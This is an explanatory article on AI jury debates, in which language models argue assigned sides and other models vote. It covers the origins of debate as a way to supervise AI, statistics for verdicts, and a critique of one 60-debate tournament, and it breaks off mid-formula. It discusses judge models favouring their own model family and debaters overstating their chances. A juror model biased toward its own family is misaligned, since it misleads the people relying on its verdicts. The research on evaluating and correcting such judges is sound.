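# AI jury debates as an evaluation method, and how reliable their verdicts are

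## What an AI jury debate is and what it is meant to measure

An AI jury debate is a debate between two language models in which a panel of other language models decides who won. Researchers run these debates to evaluate AI systems, and treat the verdict as a measure of how well a model argues, which answer to a question is correct, or which of two texts is better. The models that argue, called *debaters*, take the sides the organiser assigns them, even if they would answer differently when asked directly. The models that vote are called *jurors*. The statement under debate is the *motion*, which the Proposition defends and the Opposition attacks.

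In an invented example, the motion is "Cities should make public transport free", and the organiser prompts model A to argue for it (the Proposition) and model B to argue against it (the Opposition). A opens by arguing that fares keep poor residents away from jobs and that collecting them uses up part of the revenue. B replies that slow, infrequent service puts off more passengers than the price does, and that fares pay for frequent service. In its second speech, A proposes a property tax to replace the lost fares. B closes by arguing that the tax would do more good if spent on extra buses. Three jurors then read the transcript independently. Two vote for the Opposition because B's last point went unanswered, and the third votes for the Proposition because it found A's case on access to jobs stronger. The Opposition wins two to one, and the organiser records a win for model B.

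B had the last word and may have had the easier side, so its win does not by itself show that it argues better than A.

### Where the method came from

The debate half of the method began as a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game in which two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the paper's example, one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali when asked where to go on holiday. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.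 The judge can weigh each of these considerations as it comes up, despite being unable to list them alone.

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They considered its truth in any particular setting an empirical question, and their own test was small. The judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent committed to different digits and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the games.

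Two ingredients of the later juries were already there. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested training models to predict the human verdict and letting these models judge most debates. And because a human judge may simply believe what he or she already believed, they suggested a majority vote of several judges. One feature of their game did not survive, however. Their agents choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. In an AI jury debate the organiser hands out the sides, and a debater can lose because it drew the worse case. (Their digit experiment also fixed in advance who would lie, in order to find out whether honesty wins.)

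The grading half of the method arose because chat assistants write long, open-ended answers that no answer key covers, and human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of using a strong language model as the grader. Such a model can compare two answers, score a single answer, or grade an answer against a reference solution. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other.

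A single grader can be biased, though, and may favor the output of its own model family. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) therefore used three smaller models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, in place of one large judge. Each model scored an answer independently, and the panel's verdict was the vote or average of those scores. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on one of the three sets. The panel graded finished answers, and the study included no debate.

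Some panels discuss a text before reaching a result. In ChatEval, a system from 2023, the graders take on different personas and discuss the text's quality over several turns before their judgments are combined. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) contrasts ChatEval with the panel of Verga and colleagues. ChatEval differs from an AI jury debate because its graders debate each other, whereas the models that argue in an AI jury debate have no vote.

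### Three uses, and what a correct verdict would be

One use of AI jury debates is to rank the debaters. The prompts in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) assign each model a side and tell it to support that side "zealously". *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) ran four models through seven tournaments, each with a different judge model, and counted wins. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) had six models judge sixty policy debates. A correct verdict names the model that argued better, which has little to do with whether the motion is true, since a good debater can win with a bad case. There is no answer key for which model argued better. The best available check is a set of experienced human judges, but their verdicts are also opinions and may conflict.

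Another use is to find the correct answer to a question. Researchers test this use on questions with known answers so that they can check the verdicts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories and randomly assigned one debater to the right answer and one to a wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the human judges saw only the arguments and the short quotations that the debaters revealed. Debate is meant to be useful for questions whose answers nobody knows. The long-term interest in *When does debate help a weak judge?* is in things like research proposals, but its experiments use only code and logic puzzles because a program can verify the answers. Success on checkable questions is evidence about uncheckable ones only if jurors judge both in a similar way, which is an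 assumption.

The remaining use is to choose between two texts, with one debater arguing for each. *Tournament of Prompts* (2025) instructs one debater to highlight the strengths of "Output B", point out the weaknesses of "Output A" and stay loyal to B throughout, and gives the other debater the same instructions with A and B swapped. Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2026) built a similar system, with a judge and an optional jury, in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*. A verdict is correct if the intended readers would prefer the chosen text. Researchers can check this only roughly against human ratings, because human raters disagree with each other on a fair share of pairs.

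In 2026 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a related use that has no answer key. In *LLM-judged policy debates*, published on Overcoming Bias, two people debate a policy claim and a single language model judges. All three first write a short position on the claim, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. The debaters then submit analyses that cite expert sources, the model responds with its own analysis and a revised position, and after three rounds it gives a final verdict. Hanson argues that language models repeat conventional wisdom when asked about policy in general terms, yet can recall many of the expert findings that conflict with it. Debaters could expose that conflict. A correct verdict would then follow from the expert evidence, but people who disagree about the policy will probably also disagree about what follows from the evidence. A commenter on Overcoming Bias predicted that whoever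 spoke last would have a major advantage, because language models are quick to agree with the last thing they read. If so, the judge's score would change for a reason unrelated to expertise.

### Measures computed from verdicts

The simplest outcome-based measure is a debater's *win rate*, the share of its debates that it wins. Win rate depends heavily on the opponents, so a debater that wins 60% of its debates against weak opponents may be less skilled than one that wins 45% against strong ones.

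An *Elo rating*, which comes from chess, corrects for this. Each debater has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives a predicted chance of winning. If a debater has rating R and its opponent has rating Q, the debater's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R) / 400))

After the debate its rating changes to

new R = R + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating. Suppose model A stands at 1500, model B at 1600, and K is 32. The exponent is 100/400 = 0.25, so A's expected score is 1/(1 + 1.78), or about 0.36. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.64, about 20 points, and B loses the same amount. If A loses, it drops only about 12 points, because the formula already predicted a loss.

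Updating after every debate makes the final ratings depend somewhat on the order of the debates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) instead reports ratings from an Elo-style model that minimises the error between predicted and observed results. Every pair of debaters meets, and each debater argues both stances. Arguing both stances matters because the formula above has no term for the side. If two debaters are equally good but the Opposition wins 60% of debates on a certain motion, a debater that always argues for the Opposition will settle about 70 points above the other, and readers of the table will mistake the difference for skill.

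*Judge accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the answer key. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%. A vote doesn't show how confident a judge is, so Michael and colleagues asked their judges for probabilities. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they requested. A judge who requests two extra rounds and ends at 80% on the right answer scores about −0.42. The same confidence in the wrong answer scores about −2.42. Judges score best on average by reporting what they believe.

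Accuracy after a debate doesn't show how much the debate contributed. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study started close to 50% accuracy because they had never seen the stories. Judges of real-world claims often already have beliefs about them, so researchers have to ask for their answers both before and after the debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) compares people's accuracy before and after debates on disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. El Cronista's *Investigación de la UBA*, a newspaper report from Argentina, describes a study that did the same with both human and AI judges. Asking twice also shows how many jurors changed their answers, which overall accuracy can hide. If 20 of 100 jurors switch from wrong to right and another 20 from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same.

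When a debate question has no answer key, the *change of vote* can measure persuasion instead. In 2019, IBM's Project Debater, an early debating system, argued about preschool subsidies against the champion debater Harish Natarajan, and the organisers polled about 800 listeners before and after (ZME Science, *Artificial Intelligence can debate and it's pretty good at it*). On this measure, a side can win even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. For example, the Opposition succeeds if support for a motion falls from 70% to 60%. The change of vote is not independent of the verdict, though. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), in which a language model debated people, the human raters' own opinions tended to shift towards the side they had declared the winner.

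### Reliability, validity and confounds

*Reliability* is how consistently a panel gives the same verdict on the same debate. An organiser can measure it by giving the panel the same hundred transcripts twice and counting how often the winner stays the same. Some agreement arises by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which Verga and colleagues used to compare their panel with human annotators, corrects for it. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If the two runs agree on 80 debates and would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which many researchers would call moderate.

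*Validity* means that a verdict measures what its users think it measures. A panel that always votes for the longer speech is perfectly reliable but useless for finding the better argument. When Zheng and colleagues added a few worked examples to GPT-4's instructions, the share of its verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. They still used the shorter instructions for their main experiments, partly because of cost and partly because greater consistency might not mean greater accuracy, and the examples might introduce new biases.

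A *confound* is something that varies along with the quantity being measured, so that an observer can mistake one for the other. In the debate about free transport, model B argued the Opposition side and gave the last speech, so the effects of its skill were mixed with the effects of side and speaking order. Having the same three jurors vote again, however many times, cannot separate these effects, because they would be rereading the same debate.

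Any win rate may partly reflect which side the debater argued, so that is the first thing to check. The part of a win rate that comes from the side is the *side advantage*. It often occurs with an *order effect*, a change in the verdict due to who speaks first or last. The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, which means running the debate again with the sides or the order swapped. Irving and colleagues suggested playing two games per question so that each agent goes first once.

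Model identity is harder to balance out. A juror may show *self-preference*, a tendency to favour text from its own model or model family. If one of the two jurors who voted for B came from B's family, B may have won more because of that preference than because of its arguments. Swapping the sides doesn't fix this, because the same juror stays on the panel, so the organiser also has to change the jurors.

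The wording of the jury's instructions can also affect the verdict. Irving and colleagues gave the sample instruction that the winner is the agent who "said the most useful true thing". A juror following that rule might have disregarded the lack of any answer to B's last point, whereas a juror told to penalise unanswered points would have treated it as decisive. A tournament normally uses the same instructions throughout, so they can favour one debater's style in every debate, even when the sides are perfectly balanced. The organiser will not notice until someone reruns the tournament with different instructions.

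## A complete example: sixty debates judged by six jurors

The tournament in Prasad and Nguyen's *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* is a useful example because its appendices give the pairing rules, the jurors' instructions and a count of how the votes split. Prasad and Nguyen wanted to know whether language models can estimate their own chances of winning, and they used a jury only to decide who had won. The jury gave the Opposition more than two thirds of the wins.

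### How the debates were run

Ten language models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, argued six policy motions in 60 debates, an average of 12 debates per model and ten per motion. Each motion came with a stated burden of proof, which is what a side has to show to win. Burdens prevent the two debaters from arguing past each other, but they can make one side's job harder. In the invented motion about free public transport, for example, the debate is fairly open if the Proposition only has to show that free fares would do more good than harm. But if it has to show that free fares are the best use of the money, the Opposition can win by naming one better use.

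Prasad and Nguyen balanced the roles so that models argued on both sides over the tournament. They paired models based on their win–loss records so far, much as a Swiss-system chess tournament does, and avoided rematches with the sides swapped.

Each debate had three rounds: an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. In each round both models wrote at the same time and could read only the speeches from earlier rounds, so neither side got to reply last. In the free transport example, model B spoke last and used its speech to attack A's property tax. Under Prasad and Nguyen's rules, B would have written its final speech without seeing A's, so if A had first proposed the tax in its final speech, B could not have answered it.

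After each speech, the debater also gave a private "bet", a number from 0 to 100 for its chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen removed these bets before the jurors read the transcript, because a juror might have taken a bet of 90 as a sign that the debater's case was strong.

The panel had six jurors, two copies each of three models. The prompt set out the debate round by round, always with the Proposition's speech above the Opposition's. Each juror named a winner and stated its confidence in that choice. The side with the higher total confidence won.

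Summed confidence and a simple majority nearly always give the same winner. If four jurors vote for the Proposition with a confidence of 60 each and two vote for the Opposition with 95 each, the Proposition wins by 240 to 190. As long as no juror states a confidence below 50, two jurors can never outweigh four, because four jurors total at least 200 and two total at most 200. Summing confidence matters when the jurors split three to three. If the Proposition's three jurors state 80, 75 and 70 and the Opposition's three state 80, 80 and 70, the Opposition wins by 230 to 225 because of a five-point difference in one juror's confidence.

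### How often the jurors agreed

All six jurors agreed in 38.3% of the debates. The table below compares the splits that Prasad and Nguyen report with those that six fair coins would produce on average. The coin figures are a simple calculation and are not from their paper.

| Split of the six votes | Debates (of 60) | Share | Expected from six fair coins (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 23 | 38.3% | 1.9 |
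| 5–1 | 11 | 18.3% | 11.3 |
| 4–2 | 19 | 31.7% | 28.1 |
| 3–3 | 7 | 11.7% | 18.8 |

Six jurors voting at random would be unanimous in about 3% of debates, so these jurors were clearly responding to something in common. It might have been the quality of the arguments, or a shared preference for one side, for longer speeches or for whatever they read last. The vote splits would look the same in either case.

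The table can also be used to calculate how often two jurors agree. Six jurors form 15 pairs. In a 6–0 debate all 15 pairs agree, in a 5–1 debate ten do, in a 4–2 debate seven and in a 3–3 debate six. Over the 60 debates, that makes 345 + 110 + 133 + 42 = 630 agreements out of 900, or 70%.

More of that agreement is due to chance if the jurors tend to favour one side. Two jurors who each vote for the Opposition 75% of the time, without reading the debates, will agree in 62.5% of them. The published splits and the number of Opposition wins together imply that between 52% and 75% of all votes went to the Opposition. Correcting the 70% for chance gives a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) between 0.2 and 0.4. Even 0.4 is well below the 0.6 that many researchers would call moderate.

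The splits also put bounds on how often two copies of the same model agreed. If they always voted the same way, every debate would split 6–0 or 4–2. But 11 debates split 5–1 and seven split 3–3, so in at least 18 of the 60 debates, at least one model's two copies voted for opposite sides after reading the same transcript. Copies of the same model agreed at most 90% of the time, and possibly as little as 61%, because a 4–2 split can also occur when two models' copies disagree.

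If the two copies of each model agreed 90% of the time, jurors from different models agreed only 65% of the time, and the second copies added little to the panel. If the copies agreed much less often, the verdicts contain a good deal of randomness. A table of each juror's votes would show which was the case.

A single juror drawn at random from the six would have disagreed with the recorded winner in about 19% of debates, and a random three of the six would have named a different winner in about 12%. These figures probably understate how much the choice of jurors matters, because they only compare the panel with parts of itself, and a panel of other models could differ more.

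### The Opposition won 43 debates

The jury gave the Opposition 43 of the 60 wins (71.7%). If the sides had equal chances and the debates were independent, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur in about one in a thousand tournaments. The debates weren't fully independent, because the same ten models and six motions recurred, so the true odds are less extreme, but the result is still hard to attribute to luck. A rough 95% interval for the Opposition's underlying share of wins is 59% to 82%.

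The seven tied debates don't explain the Opposition's lead. Even if it won all seven on summed confidence, it still won 36 of the other 53 debates (68%).

On the Elo scale, a 71.7% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of about 160 points. So an average debater arguing for the Opposition did as well as a debater rated 160 points higher would do if neither side had an advantage. Role balance keeps most of this advantage out of the models' overall win rates. A model of average skill should win half its debates if it argues six on each side, and about 54% if it argues seven for the Opposition and five for the other side.

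The Opposition's share also differed between motions, but about ten debates per motion is too few to learn much from the differences. If the true share were 71.7% on every motion, the Opposition would typically win seven debates in ten, and anything from five to nine would be unremarkable. Six motions are also a small sample of what people debate. If each motion were equally likely to favour either side, all six would favour the Opposition one time in 64. So the tournament is good evidence of an Opposition advantage on these motions under these rules, and weaker evidence about debates in general.

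### What could have caused the advantage

The first possible explanation for the Opposition's advantage is the type of motion. A policy motion commits the Proposition to a particular change, and the Opposition often needs to find only one serious flaw in it. The stated burdens of proof may have reduced this asymmetry or added to it. Language models may also be better at criticising a plan than at defending one, in which case the advantage would come from the debaters and would appear with any fair jury.

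The format is another possible explanation. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, debates in which the models spoke in turn favoured the second debater, who could answer what the first had just said. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters wrote at the same time, so neither had that advantage within a round. However, the jurors always read the Opposition's speech second, so every juror read the Opposition's final speech just before voting.

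That order could have mattered. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to pick the side that spoke last, though these are old models and newer ones may behave differently. People can lean the other way. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), which balanced the speaking order, human judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. An organiser therefore can't assume that speaking last helps, or use another study's figure to correct for speaking order.

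The jurors themselves might favour the Opposition. A model that is cautious about new policies could rate objections as more convincing than proposals, whatever the order. The instructions could also favour the Opposition. For example, telling jurors to discount unsupported claims would tend to disadvantage the side that has to predict what a new policy will do.

At least four factors may have contributed to the Opposition's 71.7%, and Prasad and Nguyen's data cannot separate them because the relevant conditions never varied. The Proposition spoke first in every round of every debate, and the panel and its instructions stayed the same. The motions did vary, but comparing them only shows whether the advantage was larger on some than on others. It cannot explain the part of the advantage that all six motions had in common.

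More debates of the same kind would make that number more precise but wouldn't explain it. Changing one condition at a time would help more, and some of these tests need no new debates. A researcher could give the same 60 transcripts to the same jurors with the Opposition's speeches printed first, which would take 360 new votes. If the advantage shrank or moved to the Proposition, reading order would be a large part of the cause. The same transcripts could also be used to test other jurors or other instructions. Testing the motions would take new debates, for instance on "Cities should keep charging fares on public transport", where the Opposition would have to argue for the change.

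### Other weaknesses in the design

Two of the three juror models were also among the ten debaters. When one of them debated, two of the six jurors were copies of it. If every model debated 12 times, up to 24 of the 60 debates had jurors judging their own model. Two votes are enough to reverse a 4–2 verdict. The experiments on model identity address whether jurors favour their own model's text, which this design cannot reveal. Self-preference would mostly distort the ranking of the debaters. It would not by itself create an Opposition advantage, since the two models that both judged and debated argued on both sides.

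The pairing rule caused a different problem. Earlier verdicts decided later opponents, so a jury error also affected later debates. At the tournament's overall rates, about 72% of the models that won their first debate would have argued for the Opposition. Some would have won because of the side they drew, but the pairing rule would still treat them as strong. Matching by record also pulls win rates towards 50%, because successful models keep meeting each other.

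Each model took part in only 12 debates, so the win rates were imprecise. A model with an even chance of winning each debate will quite often win four or eight of the 12, so ranking ten models on such records is risky even with a perfect jury.

Prasad and Nguyen did not rerun debates with the sides swapped, which would have been the most direct check on side advantage. If the Opposition wins both debates of such a pair, the side probably mattered more than the difference between the models, whereas skill is the better explanation if the same model wins both. Role balance is a weaker safeguard because it only ensures that each model argues both sides at some point, possibly on different motions and against different opponents. A model could have drawn the Opposition on motions where that was an advantage and the Proposition where it did little harm. But ten models form 45 pairs, so having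 every pair debate all six motions with both assignments of sides would have taken 540 debates, nine times as many as Prasad and Nguyen ran.

Settling the 3–3 splits by stated confidence is awkward because the paper's main finding is that language models overestimate their chances in a debate, and two of the jurors were among the models it tested. Judging someone else's debate is a different task, so the overconfidence may not carry over. But models may differ in the numbers they habitually give. If one gives a confidence of 90 where another gives 70 for an equally clear case, its vote counts for more in every tie. Recording the seven tied debates as ties would have avoided this problem, as would using an odd number of jurors.

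The largest gap is the lack of a human check. In the paper's appendix on the jury, Prasad and Nguyen mention a pilot that compared the jury's evaluations with those of human experts, but they also say that no human verification exists. They first posted the paper on 25 May 2025, and both statements remain in the third version, dated 9 June. The jury is therefore best treated as unvalidated. The jurors' 70% agreement does not show whether experienced debate judges would have chosen the same winners or would also have given 43 debates to the Opposition.

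### Measuring overconfidence without the jury

These weaknesses don't affect most of Prasad and Nguyen's conclusions, which don't depend on who won. In a debate with one winner, the two debaters' chances of winning must add up to 100%. If debaters judged their chances well, their confidence would average 50% across both sides of many debates, no matter which model was stronger or how strange the jury's preferences were. Their actual confidence averaged 72.9% at the start and about 83% by the final round. In 61.7% of debates, both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of winning.

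The average cannot show which models were overconfident, because a model that states 73% might really win 73% of its debates. Prasad and Nguyen avoided needing verdicts to check this by having each model debate a copy of itself. The two copies are equally skilled, so a model whose average confidence is above 50% is overconfident. Across the models, average confidence in these debates started at 64.1% and rose to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%.

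The rise in confidence during the debate is perhaps more telling than the high opening figure, which one could excuse because neither model has yet seen the other's case. By the final speech, each has read two rounds of competent opposition from its equal, and on average this made the models more confident. Readers also focused on overconfidence in a June 2025 Bluesky thread, published on Tim Kellogg's website, about Prasad and Nguyen's paper. They noted that people are overconfident too but adjust their confidence much more often, and they did not discuss the jury.

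The jury's results add a qualification to the self-debate method, because two copies of a model have equal chances only if neither side has an advantage. If the Opposition's 71.7% win rate also held between copies, the Opposition copy would have a 72% chance of winning and the Proposition copy 28%, so 50% would be right only as an average over both sides. A stated confidence of 70% would be nearly right for the Opposition copy but 42 points too high for the Proposition copy. Even the information that each model had exactly a 50% chance would have been false for both copies, and an Opposition copy that moved from 50% to 57% would have become more accurate.

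Unequal sides don't undermine the averages. The two copies' chances of winning still add up to 100%, so an average confidence of 75.2% is about 25 points too high. The imbalance does matter when judging a single debater's confidence, or when comparing models that did not argue equally often on each side. In those cases, the confidence figures have to be separated by side and each side's benchmark has to come from verdicts, which brings back the jury that the method was meant to avoid.

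## What a verdict can show: a statistical model

In Prasad and Nguyen's tournament, the side, the reading order, the jurors and the instructions all affected the same win rates. A statistical model of a single vote gives each influence its own term, so an organiser can work out what they would learn by changing one thing and rerunning the debate.

### The odds of a single vote

The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even chance has log-odds of 0. Chances of 62%, 73% and 88% have log-odds of about 0.5, 1 and 2, while chances of 38%, 27% and 12% have log-odds of about −0.5, −1 and −2. Log-odds are convenient here because several influences can be added up, and the total always converts back to a probability between 0 and 100%.

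Suppose debaters A and B argue a motion and one juror votes. Let D be the difference in debating skill, which is positive if A is better. Let S be the advantage of arguing for the Opposition on this motion. S can differ between motions, and it is negative where the Proposition has the easier case. O is the advantage of speaking last. F is the juror's affinity for text from A's model minus its affinity for text from B's. W is how much more the wording of the instructions rewards A's way of arguing than B's. Then

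log-odds of a vote for A = D ± S ± O + F + W

The sign before S is plus when A argues for the Opposition and minus when A argues for the Proposition. The sign before O is plus when A speaks last and minus when A speaks first. The same formula can describe a whole panel's verdict, with F as the panel's overall affinity.

With only the D term, this is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths. The Elo formula is the same model on another scale, where one unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 rating points. An Elo table has no separate terms for O, F and W, so their effects end up in the ratings, as the effect of the side does. Adding terms to the model is an old idea. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting the votes of language-model judges, traces order effects in Bradley–Terry models to work from 1977. Katoch,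 Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, use a model with terms for ability, position and affinity. The formula above adds terms for the side and the wording.

Katoch and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of how large these effects are, although they come from GPT-4's comparisons of single chatbot answers, not from debates. Coming from the judge's own model family raised an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.41, enough to turn an even chance into 60%. Being shown second raised them by 0.165, enough to turn an even chance into 54%, but the 95% interval for that estimate includes zero.

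The formula leaves out two properties of jurors: severity and reliability. Severity, the tendency to give low marks, matters when jurors score each debater separately, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a model with a term for it. In a vote between two debaters, severity cancels out because a severe juror marks both down. On reliability, *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that extensions of the Bradley–Terry model usually treat all comparisons as equally reliable. A juror that casts half its votes at random would shrink every term towards zero.

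### Which exchanges cancel which terms

If the same pair debates the same motion twice, swapping sides but with A speaking last both times, the log-odds for A are D + S + O in the first debate and D − S + O in the second. These leave out F and W, which stay the same. Averaging the two gives D + O, which removes S. Half their difference is S, so the organiser also learns the size of the side advantage.

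Many formats tie the order to the side, as in Prasad and Nguyen's tournament, where jurors always read the Opposition second. Swapping the debaters' sides then flips the signs of both S and O. The average of the two log-odds is D, which is all a ranking needs, but half their difference is S + O, and the organiser has to run all four combinations of side and order to separate those two effects. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) did this in tournaments between debating strategies in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. The table uses D = 0.5, O = 0.3 and S = 0.93, the log-odds of the Opposition's 71.7% in Prasad and Nguyen's tournament.

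| A's side | A speaks | Log-odds for A | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition | last | D + S + O | 1.73 |
| Opposition | first | D + S − O | 1.13 |
| Proposition | last | D − S + O | −0.13 |
| Proposition | first | D − S − O | −0.73 |

D is the average of the four numbers, 0.5. S is half the gap between the average of the two Opposition rows, 1.43, and the average of the two Proposition rows, −0.43. O is half the gap between the average of the "last" rows and the average of the "first" rows.

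Reedi and colleagues added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the judge gave each debater over the four debates, and awarded the match to the debater with the larger total. The difference between the two totals is the sum of the four log-odds, so S and O cancel exactly. They cancel only approximately when wins are counted instead. For example, with no order effect, a debater that is ahead by 0.5 wins about 81% of its debates on the favoured side (log-odds 1.43) and 39% on the other (−0.43). That averages 60%, compared with 62% if neither side had an advantage. In this example, counting wins slightly understates the better debater's lead but doesn't change who is ahead.

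Printing the speeches in the opposite order works only if the debaters wrote them simultaneously, because a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* therefore reversed the order of speeches in its simultaneous debates and alternated which debater opened in its sequential ones. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) recommends judging every transcript twice, swapping the positions of the two answers the second time.

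When a juror gives probabilities, its two readings can also be checked against each other, because the chance it gives A when A comes first and the chance it gives B when B comes first should add up to 100%. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that language models often break this rule. If a juror gives A 69% when A comes first and B 45% when B comes first, the log-odds are 0.8 and −0.2. Half their sum, 0.3, is the advantage of coming first, and half their difference, 0.5, is the juror's preference for A.

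Removing the models' names from the transcript eliminates only the part of F that depends on the names, because a juror may still respond to a familiar style. Using a juror from a family unrelated to either debater should remove more of F. A panel with one juror from each debater's family cancels F only if the two jurors favour their own families equally.

Rewording the instructions changes W. Averaging over several versions removes the effects specific to each one but leaves any preference they all share, perhaps for quoted evidence. This shared part of W is arguably not an error, since the instructions define what counts as arguing well.

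An organiser can only estimate the effect of something that varies. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for traits that never change, such as always writing at length. Suppose A's speeches are always long, B's are always short, and jurors like long speeches. Moving 0.3 from A's skill to its length bonus leaves every predicted vote the same, so the organiser can't tell which split is right, however many votes are collected. In 48 sets of real verdicts, using 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the split. Software will still print a "corrected" skill, but that number depends on a built-in assumption, usually that skill and length are unrelated. Xu and colleagues propose presenting the same content in a short and a long version. In a jury debate, each model could argue at two lengths.

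This result also casts doubt on Katoch and colleagues' figure of 0.41 for affinity. If GPT-4 judges every comparison, whether a model belongs to GPT-4's family is a fixed trait of that model, so better answers from that family would produce the same votes as favouritism. Telling the two apart would require judges from other families.

### Equal roles and replayed debates

Eight of Prasad and Nguyen's ten models argued six times on each side, and the other two were one debate away from an even split. Perfect balance can still fail badly when S differs between motions.

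Suppose the Opposition has an advantage of 1.86 on motion X, so that it wins 87% of debates between equals, and no advantage on motion Y. Debaters A, B, C and E are equally skilled. A debates C on both motions, arguing for the Opposition on X and the Proposition on Y, so A's expected win rate is 87% on X and 50% on Y, or 68% overall. B debates E on both motions, arguing for the Proposition on X and the Opposition on Y, so B's expected win rate is 13% on X and 50% on Y, or 32% overall. A and B are equally skilled and each argues each side once, yet their expected win rates differ by 36 points. If each pair repeated both motions with sides swapped, the 87% and 13% would average out and every debater's expected win rate would be 50%.

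Replays also allow an estimate of skill that doesn't depend on S. A pair of debates can end in a sweep for A, a sweep for B or a split. The odds that A rather than B gets the sweep are the odds of A winning the first debate multiplied by the odds of A winning the second. In log-odds, that is (D + S) + (D − S) = 2D. With D = 0.5 and S = 0.93, a hundred pairs would produce about 32 sweeps for A, 12 for B and 56 splits. The many splits show only that the side mattered, so the estimate uses just the sweeps. Half the logarithm of 32/12 is 0.49, close to the true 0.5. The calculation works even if every motion has a different S, and the organiser doesn't need to know any of the values.

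Uneven schedules can also make an order effect look like a difference between models. In the comparisons that Katoch and colleagues analysed, one model appeared second far more often than first, and another did the opposite. When they corrected for position, length and affinity, the new ranking had a Kendall's tau (a measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.80 with the old one, which means that about one pair of models in ten changed order. They also simulated tournaments of 30 models whose true ranking they knew. Under Swiss-system pairing, the accuracy of rankings by win rate levelled off well below that of the corrected rankings, even in the largest tournaments. The simulation shows that the correction works when judges' biases have the form that the statistical model assumes, but real judges' biases may not.

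### How many debates a comparison needs

Even without bias, a win rate from a few debates is imprecise. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is the square root of 0.25/n, where n is the number of independent debates. With n = 12, as for most of Prasad and Nguyen's models, the standard error is 14 percentage points, so the 95% interval around 50% extends about 28 percentage points in each direction. That is roughly 200 Elo points in each direction, which is more than the side advantage.

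An organiser planning a comparison has to decide the smallest difference worth detecting, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of debates needed. Suppose the organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting that a debater's true win rate isn't 50%, using the usual 5% significance level. That takes about 780 independent debates if the true rate is 55%, about 195 if it is 60%, and about 47 if it is 70%.

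Lopsided motions require more debates, because a result that depends mostly on the side provides less information about skill. If the Opposition wins 71.7% of debates between equally skilled debaters, the organiser needs about a quarter more debates than on an even motion. If it wins 87%, the organiser needs roughly twice as many as on an even motion.

Prasad and Nguyen spent about $13 generating their debates, 240 of which were in the four main experiments. At that price, generating 780 debates would cost a little over $40, not counting the jurors' votes, so money is not the main obstacle.

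Votes on the same debate aren't independent, so adding jurors doesn't replace running more debates. If B happens to leave A's best point unanswered, every juror reads a transcript with that omission. More votes measure the quality of those particular speeches more precisely, but they give little evidence of whether B would leave the point unanswered next time, and none of how B would do arguing the other side.

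The loss can be calculated. If the votes of any two jurors on the same debate have a correlation of r, then k votes on one debate are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

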